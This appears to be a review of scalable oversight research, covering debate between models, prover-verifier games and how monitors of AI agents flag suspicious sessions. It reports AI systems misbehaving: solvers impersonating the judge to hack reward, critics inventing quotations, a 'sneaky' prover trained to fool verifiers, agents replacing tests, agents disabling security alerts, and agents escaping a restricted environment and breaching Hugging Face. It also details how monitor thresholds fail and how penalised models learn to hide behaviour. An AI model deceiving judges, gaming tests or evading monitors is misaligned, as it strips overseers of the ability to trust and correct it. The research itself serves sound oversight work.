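The comparison with consultancy can also overstate the benefit of debate. In many experiments, researchers assign the single persuader the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believes the persuader 80 per cent of the time, whether or not its answer is right, is then right 50 per cent of the time. If the persuader instead chose its own answer and was right 75 per cent of the time, the same judge would be right 65 per cent of the time. A debate that led to 60 per cent accuracy would therefore look better than consultancy with assigned answers but worse than consultancy with chosen ones.

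*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* avoids this by letting one model propose its own answer and another agree or disagree with it. The researchers tested five pairings of a stronger debating model with a weaker judge on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In three pairings, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as the judge, debate raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong answers. These judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings.

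In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less after receiving a critique, summarising the objections as if they were evidence in themselves. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. So most of the benefit came from one critique that the judge checked, at least for models that weren't trained to debate.

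Five pairings are too few to establish these conditions, and more capable models tended to meet both. In their post on the same research, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (rewritten in June 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also suggests that very weak judges struggle with opposing arguments. When two models worked through their disagreement together instead of debating, the weakest judge did 6.3 points better than with debate, while two stronger judges did about 3 points worse. This pattern appeared with one pair of models, but a second pair showed no clear differences between judges.

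### Training a solver and a critic together

Debate was meant as a way to train models, but most experiments use models that haven't been trained to debate. An early exception was *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), in which training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a single persuader brought no such improvement.

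The most informative experiment so far is by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model wrote a solution as the solver and a short argument against it as the critic. The judge then voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. Each role's reward was its share of the votes, so if six votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

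Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. About 30 per cent of the way through training, some 90 per cent of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the solver's reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6 per cent without the critic, 74.7 per cent with it and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the right answers, so the critic closed 45 per cent of the gap between the first figure and the last.

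The stability matters more than the extra 2 points, because a developer without the right answers wouldn't know when to stop training. But some of that stability may have come from slower learning. For debate, the researchers used a quarter of the learning rate and trained the solver on only half of each batch, so it had less opportunity to discover tricks. The exchange itself probably helped too. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, adding a rebuttal from the solver kept the judge more accurate than a critique alone.

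The critiques were less encouraging than the answers. The critic learned to point out real gaps in a solution, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because conceding reduced its reward. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Kenton and colleagues also cite a concurrent experiment in which the solver's answers improved while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A developer who only wants a better solver might tolerate such critiques, but couldn't safely show them to a human reviewer.

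In early trials without a word limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction like this, debate training will usually teach models to exploit the judge.

The critic was also trained separately, using the right answers. It learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, but made slow progress when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. This resembles the CD gap, although the obstacle may have been that the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent, rather than that the critic couldn't explain what was wrong.

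### Debate with human judges

A model judge may not respond to arguments as a person would. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments. People chose between a true and a false statement, read the arguments and chose again. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single persuader, who defended the false statement half the time, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

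This is weaker evidence for debate than the title suggests. The debate group's initial accuracy was below chance, so it had more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and at that size the 9-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but their test found no evidence of this (p = 1.0). When models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85 to 79, though the drop could be due to chance.

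Debate also doesn't stop rhetoric from influencing people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used detective stories in which one debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's speeches to include needless jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an attempt to make an early impression stick. Across 369 people, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used these devices (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2), although no single device had a clear effect.

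The devices helped whichever side used them, whether or not it was defending a lie. The experiment also kept the other side's speeches the same, so that side could not use debate's main defence, which is to expose a fallacy or ask what the jargon means. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges. The 8.6 points are therefore the effect of selected tricks that nobody answered, and the effect may be smaller against a good opponent.

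Current AI systems are very persuasive when nobody opposes them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than human experts, including world championship debaters. In one experiment, they were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

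The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. The study measured whether people changed their minds or gave money, not whether they came closer to the truth, so it doesn't show how well people would judge between two equally persuasive AIs arguing opposite sides. But it suggests that the word limits in the mathematics experiment would matter for people too, since someone with ten minutes can check one precise objection but not thirty plausible ones.

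### Prover-verifier games

Instead of adding an opponent to argue with an answer, a developer can train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school mathematics problems. Their training repeated three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct, using problems with known answers.
2. A larger "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, while a "sneaky" prover earned reward for wrong solutions that it accepted.
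3. The verifier trained again on the new solutions, including the ones that had fooled it.

The sneaky prover's role is to expose the verifier's weaknesses. If the verifier accepts any solution with tidy formatting, the sneaky prover will use tidy formatting, and in the next round the verifier will learn that formatting isn't evidence of correctness. The helpful prover then has to convince the verifier some other way, such as by showing each step.

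The provers were not trained on human judgements, but the effect carried over to people checking solutions under time limits. As training went on, people became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, which supports the idea that a small model can stand in for a human reader. They also became less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's solutions, which means that the same process produces a model that is good at deceiving people. The training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* produced such a model by accident.

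The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by using two models. One solves the problem and doesn't change during training, so its accuracy doesn't suffer. The other, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. The researchers report clearer solutions, but they judged this only qualitatively and haven't yet tested it on people. They also suspect that part of the original loss arose because the prover couldn't reason before writing its solution. If so, the tax may be smaller for current models that reason first.

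A translator also has to preserve the solver's mistakes. A faithful translation of the session function would make it easy to see that the loop deletes from the list it is reading. If the translator fixed the bug without saying so, the reviewer would be approving a correct program while the faulty one went into use.

Unlike debate, prover-verifier games need known answers to train the verifier. A developer who uses them on harder problems has to hope that the model will keep writing checkable solutions when there are no known answers to grade them against.

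## Monitoring AI agents: numeric suspicion scores and explained flags

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Developers often use a second system, called a monitor, to flag anything the agent does that looks wrong. They can use the monitor's output just to choose which sessions to examine more closely, without also using it as a training reward.

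*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes two common kinds of monitor: a language model that reads the agent's work and replies in words, and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. A probe returns a suspicion score, which triggers an alarm only if it passes a chosen threshold. A language model can also return a score, or it can raise an explained flag, an alarm with a written reason.

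### Why most alarms are false

Harmful sessions are rare, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents run one million sessions and ten are harmful. The monitor detects 90 per cent of the harmful sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. That gives 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so a reviewer who opens one of the 1,009 has less than a 1 per cent chance of finding any harm. If h is the share of sessions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

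share of alarms that are true = hd / (hd + (1 − h)f)

The table shows what happens to the same million sessions with other monitors.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| 60% | 0.001% | 6 | 10 | 37.5% |

A lower false-alarm rate helps the reviewer much more than perfect detection, which barely helps. But the usual way to get fewer false alarms from the same monitor is to raise the threshold, which also makes it miss more harmful sessions.

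Because harm is rare, a monitor's score can also greatly overstate the probability that a session is harmful. Suppose researchers train a monitor on equal numbers of harmful and harmless sessions, and 90 per cent of the sessions that score 0.9 are harmful. A harmful session is then nine times as likely to get that score as a harmless one. In deployment, harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to 1, so the odds that a session scoring 0.9 is harmful are only 9 to 100,000, or about 1 in 11,000. The monitor still ranks sessions in the same order.

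Researchers may not have enough harmful sessions for a balanced training set. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that when probes for spam and dishonesty had only a few positive training examples, adding many negative ones worked better on average than keeping the two groups equal.

### Setting a threshold for each monitor

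A developer can set a threshold by scoring harmless examples and choosing the cut-off that flags an acceptable share of them. That share can change when the developer uses the monitor on different work. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda trained a probe on examples of deceptive answers, then used it to look for reward hacking in code. They set three thresholds on the deception data and measured the results on the code.

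| Intended false-alarm rate | Threshold | Actual false-alarm rate on code | Reward hacking detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.85 | 0.8% | 13% |
| 5% | 0.48 | 9.6% | 51% |
| 10% | 0.29 | 39.7% | 88% |

All three rows come from the same probe, which ranked the code equally well each time. Only the threshold changed, but a developer who expected false alarms on a tenth of the honest code would have got them on two fifths. Even a small change in threshold can have a large effect. In a test on medical advice, lowering another probe's threshold from 0.98 to 0.93 raised false alarms from 10.4 to 48.1 per cent and detection from 18 to 75 per cent.

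The researchers also used language models as judges, which gave each answer a whole-number score from 0 to 10. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, but set the threshold using examples from the coding task itself because they found it hard to calibrate the judges accurately otherwise. Whole-number scores also leave few thresholds to choose from. Two of the settings they compared produced false alarms on 2.1 and 3.5 per cent of honest answers. Over a million honest sessions, those rates would produce about 21,000 and 35,000 false alarms.

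A score of 7 from one judge may not mean the same as a 7 from another, so each judge needs its own threshold. Even with separate thresholds, judges that start out similarly accurate can produce different results in training. Wong and colleagues took four judges that performed about equally well on a fixed test and used each to penalise reward hacking while a small model trained on coding problems. The more capable judges generally stayed more accurate. The model solved 19.4 per cent of the test problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, compared with 12.7 per cent with Qwen3 235B.

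Reasoning before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1, so a developer who turns reasoning on should test the judge again. Nobody checked the judges' reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how well flags with explanations work.

### Counting alarms and checking reasons

If a monitor gives each session a score, a team that can review 200 sessions a day can choose the 200 with the highest scores. If the team hires more reviewers, it can lower the score threshold for review without changing the monitor.

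Scores are also easy to audit statistically, at least for false alarms. If a monitor flags 10 of 10,000 sessions known to be harmless, its false-alarm rate is probably between 0.05 and 0.18 per cent. The detection rate is harder to measure because there are so few harmful sessions to test. If a monitor catches nine of ten harmful sessions, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 56 per cent. Random checks of ordinary work don't help much. Reviewers who read 10,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no harm can be fairly confident that fewer than about 300 in a million are harmful, but they can't tell whether the rate is as low as ten in a million.

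Alarms can be informative in bulk even when most of them are false. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company tracks flags during a training run to spot new kinds of bad behaviour and to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the run. If a monitor normally raises about 1,000 alarms per million sessions, chance alone would typically move that number by about 30, so a rise to 1,300 would need explaining. But if harmful sessions doubled from 10 to 20, the monitor would raise only nine more alarms, too few to notice. A rise can also have an innocent cause, and OpenAI warns that changes in users and tasks make such comparisons difficult.

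To decide what to do about a session, a reviewer needs to know what happened in it. OpenAI describes an agent that turned off security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it took the instruction to include notifications from the monitoring system. From a suspicion score of 0.97, a reviewer would know to look at this session, but not where in it to look. With a flag that read "The agent disabled security alerts, although the user only asked it not to send Slack messages", the reviewer could check the log for the action and the instruction. If both were there, the reviewer could restore the alerts and report how the agent had misread the request. If the user had actually asked for the alerts to be turned off, the reviewer could dismiss the flag or ask whether the user had permission to do that.

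A monitor that explains its flags still needs a threshold for which concerns to report. A threshold set only by a prompt's wording, such as "report serious violations", is harder to adjust precisely than a numerical one. If the monitor raises no flag, the reviewer has nothing to check, as when a critic finds nothing wrong.

### The reviewers' workload

At ten minutes each, reviewing the 1,009 alarms in the earlier example takes 168 hours, or about four weeks of one person's work. If written reasons let the reviewer dismiss each false alarm in two minutes, the total falls to about 35 hours. The reasons must be specific enough to check for this to work. If a flag's only explanation were "The agent's behaviour seemed deceptive", the reviewer would still have to read the whole log.

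Computer security teams already face this problem. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, write that security analysts get thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. They also cite a figure that 71 per cent of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout. These findings are about people monitoring computer networks, so they are only indirect evidence about monitoring agents. But a reviewer who sees 111 false alarms for every true one, as in the example, would have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false.

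Reviewing alarms about agents may also require more specialised knowledge. Srikumar and Nguyen imagine a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. When a monitor flags a decision, the reviewer has to work out whether the agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated against the client. A written reason could point to the relevant part of the client's file, but a reviewer who didn't know the rules could still accept a bad explanation, which would be a form of false trust. Srikumar and Nguyen advise monitoring agents according to their risk, with more attention to one that checks loan applications than to one that summarises meetings.

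False alarms from its own monitors prevent OpenAI from having staff on call around the clock for every kind of work, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report. OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. That would reduce the danger of a slow response, but a false alarm that nobody dismissed in time would interrupt legitimate work.

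### OpenAI's layered system

One way to reduce the workload is to run a cheap monitor first and use expensive ones only on what it flags. OpenAI's earlier system relied more on a single reviewer. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, March 2026) described a monitor built with GPT-5.4 Thinking that read the sessions of internal coding agents after they ended and passed suspicious ones to people. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) reported that the company had added monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions after a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught.

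The company expanded its monitoring again after agents in an internal security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that same month. It described the new system on 29 October 2026 in a post that OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page lists as *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. NDTV Profit gives a detailed account of its four layers:

1. Probes look for worrying patterns in the agent's activations. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even at the cost of false alarms, and also passes on a random sample of what they don't flag. Some kinds of work skip this layer and go straight to the next.
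2. A model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests.
3. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read more of the agent's history and run code in an isolated environment. Security investigators look for incidents that may need a response, while alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying.
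4. For sensitive work, another automated investigation compares the transcript with evidence from outside it, such as network logs, and decides whether to alert a person.

The system starts with numbers and ends with findings that someone can check. The investigators do some of the checking themselves, so an alert that reaches a person can be close to a checked critique. If an investigator reports that an agent connected to an outside server, someone can confirm it in the network log without relying on what the agent wrote about its own actions.

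Suppose the probes flag all ten harmful sessions in the million, along with 2 per cent of the harmless ones, or about 20,000. The reviewing model keeps nine of the harmful sessions and 1 per cent of the false alarms, or about 200. The investigator keeps the same nine and dismisses 95 per cent of the remaining false alarms, so people receive about 19 alerts, nine of them real. The reviewing model has read about 20,000 sessions instead of a million. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that each layer can recognise the previous layer's mistakes. If the same harmless behaviour triggered all three layers, many more false alarms would get through.

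Other companies use similar designs. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use systems that start with probes. In Anthropic's tests on attempts to get round a model's safeguards, a probe that needed almost no extra computation did about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the size of the main model. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computation for one set of safety classifiers from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent by running a light check on everything and a full analysis only on what that check flagged.

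The public evidence that OpenAI's system works consists mainly of two cases. In one, the company replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident, and the monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their restricted environment. In the actual incident, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after the escape. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes the company as believing that its staff would have had time to step in. But OpenAI ran this test itself, on the incident that had prompted the improvements, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check.

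The second case is stronger evidence because it happened during live training. In September, a model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Neither case shows how many false alarms the system raises, and OpenAI's post gives no detection rates.

OpenAI also found, according to Diario TI, that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more problems than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna. Some of that lead came from a prompt that OpenAI had optimised for Sol, so a fair comparison may require adjusting the prompt, like the threshold, for each monitor.

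### Keeping flags out of the reward

Developers also monitor agents during training, and must decide whether a flag should affect the reward. OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the flagged example in the training data. According to NDTV Profit, the company is concerned that a model penalised for revealing bad behaviour in its reasoning could learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. Leaving the reward unchanged also means training doesn't have to wait for an investigation to finish.

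Wong and colleagues tested the opposite approach. In their coding task, an answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for being valid code, and the model could cheat by replacing the tests. If a flagged answer loses 3 points and the monitor is right 90 per cent of the time, a successful cheat earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3, or 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt passes about 35 per cent of the time and the monitor wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest attempts, so an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3, or 1.25 points on average. The model therefore earns more by being honest, provided that the monitor's accuracy doesn't change as the model learns.

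Real monitors didn't meet that condition. The researchers simulated monitors that made random mistakes, and those with 70 and 90 per cent accuracy did at least as well as real probes and judges that had been equally or more accurate before training. A real monitor's mistakes, unlike random ones, follow a pattern that a model can learn. Penalties had to be strong enough to discourage cheating, but stronger ones made the model more likely to learn to satisfy the monitor rather than stop cheating.

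Penalties worked considerably better with easier training problems, a lower threshold and a more capable judge. In the medical task, they reduced sycophancy by 23.2 percentage points compared with training without a monitor, and didn't make the model's answers worse. When the model wrote short biographies, the same changes reduced the share padded with invented facts by 86.2 points. Like Trębacz and colleagues, the researchers recommend accepting many false alarms when no person has to review them.

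These experiments used one small model and tasks where the researchers already knew what cheating looked like. A developer watching for unfamiliar behaviour has more reason to keep the monitor separate from the reward, so that its flags remain useful evidence of what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls this property monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The separation is never complete, because a developer who changes or stops a training run after seeing the flags is still selecting for models that get flagged less. But that pressure is much weaker than a penalty on every flagged answer, and someone has time to check whether the flags were right.
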